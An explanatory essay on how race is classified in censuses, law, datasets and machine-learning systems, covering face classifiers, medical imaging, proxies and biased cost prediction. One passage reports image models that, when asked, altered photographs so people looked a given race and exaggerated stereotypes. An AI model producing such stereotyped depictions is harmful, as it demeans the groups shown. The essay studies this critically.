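| 2000 | Let people choose more than one race |

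The 1890 census would have classified a woman with one Black great-grandparent as an octoroon. In 1900, according to Benthall, the census dropped the mixed categories, which put her under "Negro". "Mulatto" returned for 1910 and 1920, then disappeared for good in 1930, when she would have been "Negro" again. These classifications assume that the census taker knew about the great-grandparent. Before 1960, census takers mostly decided a person's race themselves, sometimes from appearance or from how the neighbours treated the person, so they might equally have recorded her as white.

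Naturalisation law used yet another list, which included only white people and, from 1870, people of African descent. Under that law, the Supreme Court ruled Takao Ozawa and Bhagat Singh Thind ineligible for citizenship. The census categories at the time, set in 1920, were White, Black, Mulatto, Chinese, Japanese, American Indian, Filipino, Hindu and Other (Scommegna, 2020). Ozawa would have been "Japanese". Thind, a Sikh, would have been "Hindu", which the census used for all Asian Indians whatever their religion. The Court equated "white" with "Caucasian" in Ozawa's case, but about three months later it dropped that test for Thind and held that "white" meant what the common man understood by it. The government then stripped dozens of Indian immigrants of their citizenship. The census counted Asian Indians as white in 1970 and has counted them as Asian since 1980.

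The OMB has set the federal race categories since 1977 through Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) explains that the directive is meant to keep race data comparable across federal agencies. The government describes the categories as social definitions, not biological or genetic ones, so the federal race column has long officially recorded social race.

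People have reported their own race on the census for decades, but the Census Bureau edits their answers. According to Pew Research Center, if someone ticks only "some other race" and writes in "Haitian" and "Moroccan", the bureau reclassifies them as Black and White, because it counts Haitian origins as Black and North African ones as White. If someone leaves the question blank, the bureau usually assumes that they have the same race as someone else in the household.

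Such rules can change how millions of people are classified. The number of Americans recorded in the census with two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, or from 2.9% of the population to 10.2%. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the rise to changes in how it worded the questions and coded the replies, though the country also became more mixed. A researcher who compared the two censuses without knowing this would badly overestimate how fast the population had changed.

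### The 2024 standard and the 2030 census

The OMB's March 2024 revision brought the list to seven categories and merged the race and Hispanic questions into one. The Moroccan whom the bureau had recoded as White would now be "Middle Eastern or North African". Some critics expect the merged question to undercount Afro-Latinos, who may tick only "Hispanic or Latino".

As of December 2026 this standard is in force, but its future is doubtful. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that the revisions "continue to be in effect" but gave agencies six more months, until September 2029, to adopt them. Mark Calabria, the government's chief statistician, described this delay as time for agencies to prepare "while we review", according to Michigan Public (2025). The Office of Management and Budget (2026) then gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their adoption plans.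 The Census Bureau has also dropped the new question from the 2027 round of its largest annual survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*.

In September 2026 the Census Bureau went further and proposed not asking about race at all in the 2030 census. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count should be "colorblind" and lists race among "immaterial personal characteristics". The public had until 2 November to comment and sent 149,928 responses, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the plan. The bureau must give Congress its list of census topics by 1 April 2027.

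Federal race statistics would continue after the change, because other surveys could still ask about race and the bureau could take it from government records, as it already does in some of its work. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the bureau has not explained whether records would replace people's own answers in 2030. If they did, the census would return to ascription, which it began to give up in 1960. Instead of having a census taker record race at the door, the bureau would use an entry that a clerk or the person themselves had made earlier for another purpose.

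### Brazil's list

Respondents to Brazil's census choose their "colour or race" from five answers: white, black (*preta*), brown (*parda*), yellow and Indigenous. In 2022, 45.3% chose brown, 43.5% white and 10.2% black. Brazilian law defines the Black population as black and brown people together, which was 55.5% of the country. An analyst who translated *preta* as "Black" and ignored this definition would count only 10.2%.

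Brazilian employers also report their workers' race to the government, and different employers often report different races for the same worker. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose, 2022) notes that Cornwell, Rivera and Schmutte (2017) used these reports to compare changes in workers' recorded race with changes in their wages. Wages tended to rise when a worker moved from an employer who reported them as nonwhite to one who reported them as white, and to fall when the change went from white to nonwhite.

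Brazil reserves some university places and government jobs for Black applicants. Applicants declare their own race, and panels then check the claim by the applicant's appearance alone. Ancestry, such as having a Black grandmother, does not count as evidence.

Louisiana used nearly the opposite rule. A 1970 law made a person legally Black if one thirty-second of their ancestry was Black. In 1982 Susie Guillory Phipps, who had lived as a white woman, sued the state to be classified as white. A state genealogist traced her descent from a white plantation owner and his Black mistress, and she lost. A Brazilian panel would presumably have rejected her for a place reserved for Black candidates because she looked white.

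### Five things in one column

Phipps's family tree, her looks and her own account of herself gave different answers. The sociologist Wendy Roth has separated the dimensions of race that a single column merges. Suppose that the man in the Broward record grew up in Miami with Haitian parents. His entries might look like this:

| Dimension | Where the information comes from | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
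| Self-identification | The man himself | Haitian |
| Observed race | Someone else's judgement of him | Black |
| Reflected race | What he believes others take him for | African American |
| Ancestry | Family history or a DNA test | Mostly West African, some French |
| Appearance | A measurement, such as a skin-colour chart | 7 on a scale of 10 |

These entries all differ, but none is a mistake. Roth divides the first two further. A man who calls himself Haitian may have to tick a different box if the form doesn't list "Haitian". An officer who only sees him may classify him differently from one who also hears his accent and reads his surname. People who label photographs of faces for training data record observed race from the picture alone.

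Observers also disagree with one another. Barack Obama identifies as African American. In a 2010 Pew poll that Rose cites, more than half of Black respondents saw him as Black, but fewer than a quarter of white respondents did. The values in a column of observed race therefore depend on who the observers were, which hardly any dataset records.

Which dimension of race a researcher needs depends on the question. To find out whether police stop Black drivers more often, it helps to know what race the officer perceived, because an officer cannot act on a self-description they have never heard. Someone studying how the expectation of discrimination affects people's health would want reflected race. Appearance matters separately, since among people who identify as Black, those with darker skin face worse stereotypes about ability and crime. Rose criticizes most research on discrimination for using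 whatever racial coding is in the data without considering which dimension the question requires.

How well the sheriff's labels suit the ProPublica analysis depends on how they were assigned. If officers assigned them by sight, they may be close to what a researcher would want for studying whether judges or officers treated defendants differently because of how they looked. If defendants reported their own race, the labels would be better suited to describing who was in the jail than to detecting how others saw them.

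### How often the dimensions disagree

A person's recorded race can change even when the question stays the same. Carolyn Liebler and colleagues linked the 2000 and 2010 census records of 162 million people and found in 2017 that 6% had a different race or Hispanic origin recorded in 2010. The share was 3% for people who had been non-Hispanic white in 2000, 6% for Black people and 9% for Asians. It was much higher for American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people who had marked several races. Some of the answers changed because a different person filled in the form. One member of a household often answers for everyone, and that may have been a father in 2000 and a daughter in 2010.

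Agreement varies more when self-identification is compared with someone else's judgement. Elizabeth Arias and colleagues at the US National Center for Health Statistics matched death certificates with what the dead had reported about themselves in earlier surveys. Funeral directors complete the race entry on the certificate, ideally after asking the family. The two sources nearly always agreed for white and Black people, and the error was about 3% for Hispanic and Asian people. But 40% of those who had called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native had another race on their death certificate. Death rates calculated from the certificates alone would therefore be much too low for American Indians.

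Hospitals offer a comparison between ascription and ancestry. *Accuracy of Administratively-Assigned Ancestry for Diverse Populations* set the race that staff had entered in medical records against ancestry estimated from DNA. It measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

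Kappa can be much lower than the raw agreement rate because it discounts agreement expected by chance. Suppose two clerks each label 90% of patients white and the rest Black. If they assigned the labels at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of patients. If they agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In the hospital data, agreement (kappa) was 0.872 overall, 0.964 for patients of African descent and 0.906 for those of European descent, but lower for some other groups. Staff used the codes for Native American and Indian patients so ambiguously that the researchers could conclude little about those groups. A dataset's race column may therefore be fairly reliable for its two largest groups and nearly useless for a smaller one, and an overall accuracy figure would not show this difference.

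High agreement about the group also leaves much unknown about the person. *Race, Ethnicity and Ancestry in Unrelated Transplant Matching*, a study for the US marrow donor registry, found that African ancestry ranged from 20% to 95% among people who identified as "Black or African American". Someone at the lower end has mostly European ancestry but is still classified as Black under American rules.

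When analysts merge self-reported racial categories, the categories can appear to match genetic ancestry more closely than they do. *Genomic supremacy* criticises a study that collapsed 23 self-reported groups into seven before comparing them with genetic ancestry, arguing that this artificially inflated the association. Someone using the finished dataset would see only the seven merged groups and could not tell what participants had originally chosen.

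### Can prison change a person's race?

Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner argue that some of these disagreements are systematic rather than ordinary noise, using a survey that began following young Americans in 1979. In most years until 1998, interviewers recorded what race they thought each respondent was, and this classification changed at least once for about a fifth of respondents. In a 2012 paper, Saperstein and Penner reported that such changes, and changes in how respondents classified themselves, were associated with events such as losing a job, marrying or going to prison. People who had been imprisoned were more likely to be classified as Black afterwards, and less likely to be classified as white, than comparable people who had not.

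If this is right, part of the link between race and prison exists because imprisonment affects which race is recorded. Americans associate prison with Black people, and that association may make an interviewer more likely to classify a man who has been in prison as Black, or make the man more likely to identify himself that way.

Rory Kramer, Robert DeFina and Lance Hannon countered in 2016 that recording errors could produce the same pattern. This is not obvious, because random errors should affect prisoners and everyone else alike.

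In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 80,000 are white and 20,000 are Black, and nobody's race ever changes. Interviewers record the wrong race 1% of the time, regardless of whether a person has been to prison. Between two interviews, 1% of the white people and 5% of the Black people go to prison. A researcher then takes everyone recorded as white at the first interview and checks their recorded race at the second.

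| Recorded as white at the first interview | Went to prison | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| White | 792 | 78,408 |
| Black, recorded wrongly | 10 | 190 |
| Recorded as Black at the second interview | 18 | 972 |
| Share who seem to have changed from white to Black | 2.2% | 1.2% |

In this example, prison has no effect on how interviewers record race, yet it appears to nearly double the chance that a person first recorded as white is later recorded as Black. The first interviewer mistakenly records a few Black people as white. Because Black people in the example are more likely to go to prison, they make up a larger share of the "white" people who go to prison than of those who don't, and the second interviewer corrects nearly all of these mistakes.

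Alba, Insolera and Lindeman raised a different objection in 2016, arguing that much of the change occurs among people with racially mixed families and so reveals little about how stable race is for most Americans. Rose accepts that they may be right but still thinks shifting identity is a real feature of the survey.

In a 2011 experiment, Jonathan Freeman, working with Penner, Saperstein and others, showed participants computer-generated faces and asked whether each was Black or white. Participants were more likely to call the same face white when it was shown with a suit and tie than with a janitor's overalls. Errors in earlier records cannot explain this result, because the faces were identical. Clothes made the most difference when the face was ambiguous, which fits what Alba and colleagues found about mixed families. Signs of status probably do affect the race that others see, mainly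 for people whose appearance is ambiguous, but the survey figures exaggerate how often this happens.

People who build classifiers call the labels they treat as correct the "ground truth", and what they conclude about it depends on which of the two readings of the survey they accept. If the changes are errors, each person has a true value, and an analyst can get closer to it by collecting several records per person and using the majority value. But the analyst first has to decide which dimension of race the true value belongs to. Everyone in the imaginary survey above had a true race because the example stipulated one.

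If the changes are real, two conflicting records can both be correct, since each records how a particular interviewer saw the man on a particular day. Taking the majority label would then discard information. Treating race as fixed before the events under study would also be risky. Everyone in the Broward data had been arrested, and an officer who knew a man's criminal history, or saw him in jail clothes, may have been more likely to enter "Black". COMPAS also used criminal history to calculate its scores. For any defendants affected, recorded race and score would be linked partly because both reflected the same past arrests. There may have been few such defendants, but nobody can estimate the number without knowing how the office assigned its labels.

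### A DNA test as evidence of race

Ralph Taylor, who owns the Orion Insurance Group in Washington State, had lived as a white man until a DNA test in 2010 estimated his ancestry as 90% Caucasian, 6% Indigenous American and 4% sub-Saharan African. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, gives the test's margin of error as 3.3%. If that means percentage points, his African share could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 7.3%. Taylor began to identify as multiracial and applied to have his company certified as a minority business, which would help it win public contracts.

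Other people also describe themselves differently after such tests. *Multiple measures for self-identification improve matching donors with patients* surveyed marrow donors, about 5% of whom had taken one. Among donors who gave their race as Black alone, 62% of the test-takers listed sub-Saharan African ancestry, compared with 14% of the rest. People who buy tests may already have been more interested in their African roots, so the tests may not explain the whole gap. Taylor wanted to change race, but none of these donors had done so.

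Washington's agency for minority businesses had no criteria for who belonged to a minority race, and it eventually approved Taylor as a minority owner, according to *Lynnwood man tried to use a home DNA test*, a Seattle Times article reposted by Mixed Race Studies. But the agency also handled applications to a federal programme for disadvantaged businesses, and it rejected his application to that programme although it had the same DNA test result.

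The federal rules presumed that Black Americans were disadvantaged, and defined them as people with origins in any of the Black racial groups of Africa. Read literally, that could cover a man with 4% African ancestry, and perhaps everyone alive, since all humans have distant African ancestors. But an agency with good reason to doubt a claim could ask whether the applicant had long presented himself as a member of the group and whether the relevant community regarded him as one. The definition therefore used ancestry, while the check used self-identification over time and observed race. Taylor met the definition, at least on paper, but failed both parts of the check.

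Taylor sued, but a federal district court ruled against him in *Orion Insurance Group* in 2017, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in December 2018 (Holland & Knight, 2019). He reapplied and was denied again, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2022) rejected his appeal.

In *The Legal Weaponization of Racialized DNA*, Kahn (2021) describes the case as part of a wider reversal in American politics. Liberals have long held that race is a social construct, but a Democratic attorney general based a fraud case against a drug company on racial differences in the frequency of certain gene variants, and a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination hired a geneticist to demonstrate her Native American ancestry. Conservatives once defended genetic explanations of racial inequality, but some now argue that race is a social construct and that racial categories are therefore too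 arbitrary for the law to use. A federal appeals judge in Texas made a similar argument against affirmative action, citing an anti-racist biologist.

That conclusion does not follow. Citizenship and marriage are social creations too, and courts decide every day who is a citizen and who is married. A court needs a rule that suits the purpose of the law. A programme that exists to compensate for how people have been treated can reasonably ask how others have treated the applicant, and Taylor offered no evidence that race had ever held him back. The judge would have a better case against a form that asks for "race" without specifying which kind. Washington's state programme had roughly that problem when it approved Taylor.

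The Department of Transportation removed the racial presumption from its programme in October 2025, and owners of every race now have to prove their disadvantage individually.

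## What does a classifier trained to recognise race learn?

A face-based race classifier takes a photograph and returns a race, usually with a confidence score. Its training labels mostly come from strangers judging by appearance, so it learns to predict which label such people would give to a new face. The output looks like a fact about the person because it doesn't show the choices that went into the labels.

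### Building a race classifier

*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) describes these choices in unusual detail. Researchers were still using its dataset of 108,501 labelled faces to test new models in 2026.

FairFace starts with the US Census Bureau's categories and adjusts them. It counts Latino as a race, on the grounds that people can judge it from a face, and separates groups such as Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian because they "look clearly distinct". It drops Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because data collection turned up very few examples. The remaining categories are White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. A classifier trained on this list will assign a Navajo woman one of those seven races, and its output won't show that "Native American" was not an option.

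Most of the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. After labelling a first random batch, Kärkkäinen and Joo estimated the racial make-up of each country's photographs, and they stopped drawing on the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces. The seven groups ended up roughly equal in size, which corrected a fault in older datasets, where most faces were white. But hardly any town has this mix, and in doubtful cases a classifier is influenced by how common each label was in training. One trained on equal groups may therefore label too many people Southeast Asian in a place where few Southeast Asians live.

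Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then judged each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the "ground truth". If all three disagreed, three more workers judged the face. Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the image if those three also failed to agree.

Suppose that half of all workers would call a certain man Latino, 30% would call him white and 20% Middle Eastern. The chance that at least two of three workers say "Latino" is 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 50%, and the chance that all three disagree is 6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 18%. Counting the second round gives these results:

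| Label | Workers who would choose it | Chance that it becomes the ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Latino | 50% | 59.0% |
| White | 30% | 25.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 20% | 12.3% |
| None (image discarded) | | 3.2% |

If the man ends up as "Latino", the label doesn't show that half of all workers would have chosen something else. The rule also removes some of the most disputed faces. If workers were evenly divided among all seven races on a face, the rule would discard it 37% of the time. The finished dataset therefore makes race look easier to see than it is.

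Training then treats a two-to-one vote exactly like a unanimous one. The classifier learns to produce a raw score *z* for each race, and the usual formula turns these into percentages that add up to 100:

p(race *k*) = e^*z*<sub>*k*</sub> / Σ e^*z*<sub>*j*</sub>, summed over every race *j* on the list

Suppose the man gets 60% for Latino, 22% for White, 13% for Middle Eastern and 5% for the other four categories together. If "Latino" were not on the list and the other raw scores stayed the same, White would rise to 22/40, or 55%. A program that prints only the top answer would then label the same face White. At best, a score of 60% means that annotators would give that label to about 60% of similar faces, not that the man has a 60% chance of calling himself Latino.

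Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their classifier on pictures from Twitter, news outlets and protests, which crowd workers had also labelled. On average, its labels matched the workers' for 93% of white faces and 82% of Black faces, but only 38% of Southeast Asian faces and 25% of Latino faces. These results give little support to the assumption that Latino is a race people can judge from a face.

Most face datasets come with much less information about their labels. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, examined 92 image databases mentioned in research papers from 2014 to 2019. Fifteen labelled every image with a race or skin colour. Only six of the fifteen explained how the labels were assigned, and three gave a source for their categories. One used two races, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". The documentation for MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection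 of celebrity photographs, listed "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" as "all the major races in the world".

MORPH, a database of photographs from public records, listed 33 people under more than one race. Its makers gave some of them the race that appeared in at least half of their records, chose a race for others by looking at their photographs, and labelled the hardest cases "Other". Anyone who trains a classifier on the corrected file sees only one race per person.

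### Do face datasets mean the same thing by "Black"?

If a classifier learns its annotators' habits, researchers can use it to compare those habits across datasets. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained a separate classifier on each of four face datasets: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four had categories for Black, White, Asian and South Asian people. Each classifier then labelled faces from the other three datasets.

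Every classifier did worse on other datasets than on its own. The one trained on BFW matched 90% of the labels in its own dataset, but an average of 72% in the others and 64% in FairFace. The one trained on RFW fell from 93% to 81%. These figures are still far above the 25% expected from guessing among four equal groups, so the datasets' labels clearly have a good deal in common.

In the two datasets with many photographs of each person, the classifiers disagreed mostly about particular people, not about occasional bad pictures. Khan and Fu measured agreement with a version of kappa for more than two raters, and found it was highest for faces labelled Black (0.78) and lowest for faces labelled White (0.615). To see who fell between categories, they collected small sets of faces from eight ethnic groups.

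| Ethnic group | Faces | Agreement among the four classifiers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

Gambians and Ethiopians are both African, but the classifiers agreed far more about Gambians. Khan and Fu think the datasets contain a narrow range of Black faces, perhaps because most African Americans have West or Central African ancestors. If they are right, the high agreement on "Black" reflects a shared stereotype. The samples are small, but the differences are large enough to take seriously.

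The reason the datasets conflict is less certain. Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. For three of the four datasets, the classifiers trained on its thirds agreed with one another more than the four original classifiers did, despite having much less data. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow different rules for assigning race. But classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset also share its gaps, and may give the same wrong answer for a kind of face the dataset lacks. The conflict could therefore come from which faces the datasets include as well as from how people labelled them. Either way, an engineer who reduces errors for "Black" faces in one dataset cannot assume that the improvement will carry over to another.

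All four datasets use broadly American categories, and the problem grows when a dataset labelled in one country is used in another. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that "Black" in Australia refers to Aboriginal people, and that many people whom Americans would call Black belong to a separate "coloured" category in South Africa. In Mickel's hypothetical example, developers label a dataset by the Australian definition without saying so, and a team in the United States later reuses it and measures fairness for the wrong people.

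### Asking a chatbot what race someone is

Most commercial providers had stopped offering race classifiers by 2019, according to Kärkkäinen and Joo. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have made such a product unnecessary, because a user can ask one to classify a face by race.

*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested several small, openly available models on about 2,000 FairFace images, asking them to choose among the dataset's seven race categories. The best model matched the labels 69% of the time. All the models did poorly on Latino and Southeast Asian faces, and one got none of either right when the image showed little besides the face. When more background was visible, that model's accuracy on East Asian faces rose by 24 percentage points, apparently because it was classifying race partly from the surroundings.

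Two of the models shared a training procedure and an image-processing component but used different language models. One labelled 84% of Southeast Asian faces and 63% of Latino faces as East Asian, while the other mostly labelled these faces as Indian or white. Atabuzzaman and Thomas stress that FairFace's labels record perceived race, so accuracy means agreement with annotators. But ambiguous labels alone cannot explain why two models make such different mistakes on the same pictures. These models are far from the strongest available in 2026, and a better one would probably score higher, but even a perfect score would only mean that it had reproduced the annotators' majority votes.

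Reported accuracy also depends heavily on the task. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained a simple classifier on the numerical summaries that vision-language models make of faces. The classifier reached 95.84% accuracy, but on a different dataset with only four ethnic groups.

In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two well-known models to alter photographs so that the people looked Hispanic, Black, White or Asian. The models often complied, and the altered faces often exaggerated stereotypes. Refusals depended on the group requested and varied between attempts. The same biases could reappear when the models described people in words.

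### Race in an x-ray

Faces show the features that people ordinarily use to judge race, but radiologists generally believe that they cannot recognise a patient's race from an X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that a trained model can. The paper defined race as a social, political and legal construct and used patients' self-reported race as the labels.

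The models had an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.91 to 0.99 on x-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. For the label "Black", AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient gets a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen patient of another race. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The chest x-ray models also worked on datasets from other hospitals.

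Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation by testing whether simpler information would do as well.

| Information available to the model | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest x-ray without bone density information | 0.95 to 0.96, for Black patients |
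| Whole chest x-ray | Above 0.95 |

They also cut the x-rays into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference to how well the models recognised race, and a single square was usually enough. The models still worked on images filtered so heavily that a person could no longer make out the anatomy. In two of the datasets, all the patients had been imaged in the same places by the same procedures, so differences in equipment are an unlikely explanation. The team could not identify what the models were using.

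Later that year, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, offered a partial explanation from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their models recognised sex well but race poorly, with AUCs for race of 0.63 to 0.71 at a second hospital. The researchers then deliberately skewed the data. In one version, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the others were women. As they made the imbalance in age or sex more extreme, the AUC for race rose as high as 0.85, about what the models achieved for age or sex itself. When most white patients were men and most others were women, a model could score well on race by recognising sex.

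This shows how a model can predict race accurately by detecting something else that differs between racial groups. It does not settle how the x-ray models recognised race, because Gichoya and colleagues found that their models worked about equally well across age groups and in both men and women. Many smaller differences in health, treatment or ancestry might together have the same effect, but neither team showed that they do.

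### If a machine can detect race, is race biological?

Duffy and colleagues warn that such results can send "the dangerous and false message that race reflects distinct biological features". That conclusion does not follow from the results, for several reasons, though it is tempting, especially when the evidence comes from inside the body.

Models can detect many traits that are not biological. A model could probably tell rich patients from poor ones by the fillings in their dental x-rays. Models can also detect race without any information about the body. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, identified the race of 1,000 local elected officials in the United States with 90.4% accuracy from their names and cities. A method that used their photographs along with their names was less accurate. Some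 of the officials may have been in the model's training data, but answers drawn from that data would not be based on biology either.

Bodies carry traces of how people live, including what care they could get and which illnesses went untreated, so a defender of the inference can't rely on the fact that an x-ray shows the body alone. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity even from vital signs alone. Success of that kind doesn't show whether the signal comes from ancestry, illness, treatment or the measuring device.

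Some of the signal in faces, and perhaps in x-rays, is surely inherited. But as Edwards showed for genes, many weak signals together can identify a group without making it a natural division. The classifier gets its groups from the labels it is trained on. If the man from Broward County had an x-ray taken in São Paulo, a model trained on American patients would presumably still label him Black, however Brazilians would classify him.

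Biological race would support the stronger prediction that classifiers trained separately in different places should find the same groups, as separate laboratories do with blood types. Khan and Fu's classifiers agreed on Koreans and Icelanders but not on Filipinos, Sardinians or Baloch. This result is compatible with racial population naturalism but not with the older idea of discrete races.

### Facebook's "ethnic affinity"

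In the 2010s, Facebook let advertisers in the United States select people by an "ethnic affinity" of African American, Hispanic or Asian American. Benthall recounts that the company inferred this affinity from users' activity, such as the pages and posts they engaged with, and did not ask them for their race. ProPublica found that advertisers could use these categories to exclude people from housing advertisements, although the Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits racial discrimination in housing. The government opened an investigation and Facebook withdrew the feature.

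Facebook argued, correctly in one sense, that affinity was not the same thing as race. A white woman who followed enough Black musicians and newspapers might have been counted as having an African American affinity, while a Black man with other interests might not. The category was neither self-identified nor observed race, since users had not reported it and nobody had looked at them.

But the defence matters little to someone looking for a flat. If the system correctly guessed that a user was Black, and a landlord had chosen to exclude Black users, that person lost the same opportunity as an applicant turned away at the door and was less likely to find out. The system could guess race because friendships, neighbourhoods and tastes in the United States partly follow racial lines. Benthall takes Facebook's ability to profile people this way as a sign that race is much more than a characteristic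 of individuals.

### When predictions become data

People often use a classifier's output as labels. This happened within FairFace itself, where Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a model on the first round of workers' votes and rechecked by hand the images on which the model and the workers disagreed. They did not recheck the images on which the two agreed, so this step would have missed a bias common to both. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that other researchers later added automatic skin-tone labels to the same images.

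Language models have made labelling people by race or ethnicity cheaper. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) used a large model's guesses about people's ethnicity to train smaller models that anyone can run for free. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), which presents a dataset of 100,000 images, had several language models label race and 14 other attributes, and scored them against human annotations as the ground truth. The dataset includes cartoon characters, which have no ancestors and cannot report a race, so their race labels can only record what viewers take the drawings to show.

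Each time a classifier is trained on existing labels, some of the disagreement behind those labels can be lost. Half of the workers would have called the man in the earlier example something other than Latino. A classifier that learned the most common answer for faces like his would label them all Latino, and a second classifier trained on those labels would get no sign that the workers had disagreed. If an auditor then compared the two classifiers, their near-perfect agreement would look like evidence of accuracy. This is reification, which means treating a category that people made as if it were a natural property of the person.

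Some new datasets also reuse images from old ones. RFW, one of the four datasets that Khan and Fu compared, consists of pictures from Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M. That collection is no longer available, but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that people continue to use withdrawn datasets and those derived from them. Khan and Fu worry that wealthy countries, which produce most datasets, are exporting their own racial categories in this way.

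Predictions can also change the people they describe. Benthall describes a cycle in which institutions classify people by race, separate them, and give them unequal opportunities, and the resulting inequality seems to confirm the classification. An affinity category that kept Black users from seeing homes in white neighbourhoods would have helped preserve the segregation that made those users easy to identify. Scheuerman and colleagues report that the Chinese government has used facial classification trained to pick out people who look Uyghur. A man it flags by mistake may still be stopped and questioned as a Uyghur, and the police record of that stop could become a label in a later dataset.

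## How can a system that is never told anyone's race still sort people by it?

A race-blind system, one without race among its inputs, can still sort people by race if its other inputs carry the same information. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* (Gamal, 2026), most machine learning systems in the United States are race-blind because programmers leave race out to comply with anti-discrimination law.

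Suppose a lender wants to predict who will default, and all it knows about borrowers is whether they live in the north or the south of their city. Half the borrowers are Black and half are white. Because of segregation, 80% of the Black borrowers live in the south and 80% of the white borrowers live in the north. Living in the south raises the risk of default by 2 percentage points, while being Black raises it by 10 because local employers lay off Black workers first.

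| Borrower | Actual risk of default | Risk predicted by the race-blind model |
|---|---|---|
| White, north | 5% | 7% |
| White, south | 7% | 15% |
| Black, north | 15% | 7% |
| Black, south | 17% | 15% |

The model can only learn the average risk for each half of the city, which is 0.2 × 7% + 0.8 × 17% = 15% in the south and 7% in the north. It therefore treats southerners as 8 points riskier, although the address itself accounts for only 2 of those points. The other 6 come from the layoffs, which the model picks up through the address. On average, it gives Black borrowers a risk of 13.4% and white borrowers 8.6%. If employers treated everyone alike, the address would add only 2 points.

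This lender's model cannot distinguish a Black southerner from a white one, but a model with more inputs often can. Edwards's point that many weak signals together can identify a group applies to shopping habits as well as to genes, and a company may hold thousands of facts about what people buy. Deleting the address would then do little to prevent sorting by race. The legal scholar Talia Gillis simulated credit pricing with mortgage data and, as Gamal reports, found that intuition is a poor guide to which inputs act as proxies. A zip code can reveal less about race than an unexpected combination of other inputs.

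Arrest records raise a further problem because they record what the police did, which depends on where they patrol as well as on how people behave. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, cite the writer Cathy O'Neil's argument that a tool for predicting reoffending will penalise Black people if it uses zip codes or relatives' contact with the justice system, because the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely. O'Neil makes a similar point about car insurers that track driving. Someone who commutes to a badly paid job at odd hours, through areas with bad safety statistics, will pay more however carefully they drive.

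### Predicting cost instead of need

A model can disadvantage one group because of what it predicts, even if its inputs are unobjectionable. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) that the algorithm passed over many sick Black patients.

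The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the data behind the scores. Patients had reported their own race, and the Black group included everyone who identified as Black. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors were asked to consider others with scores above the 55th percentile.

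The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including practical obstacles such as transport, childcare and work, distrust of doctors, and doctors' attitudes to Black patients. In an experiment they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Whatever the causes, an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were.

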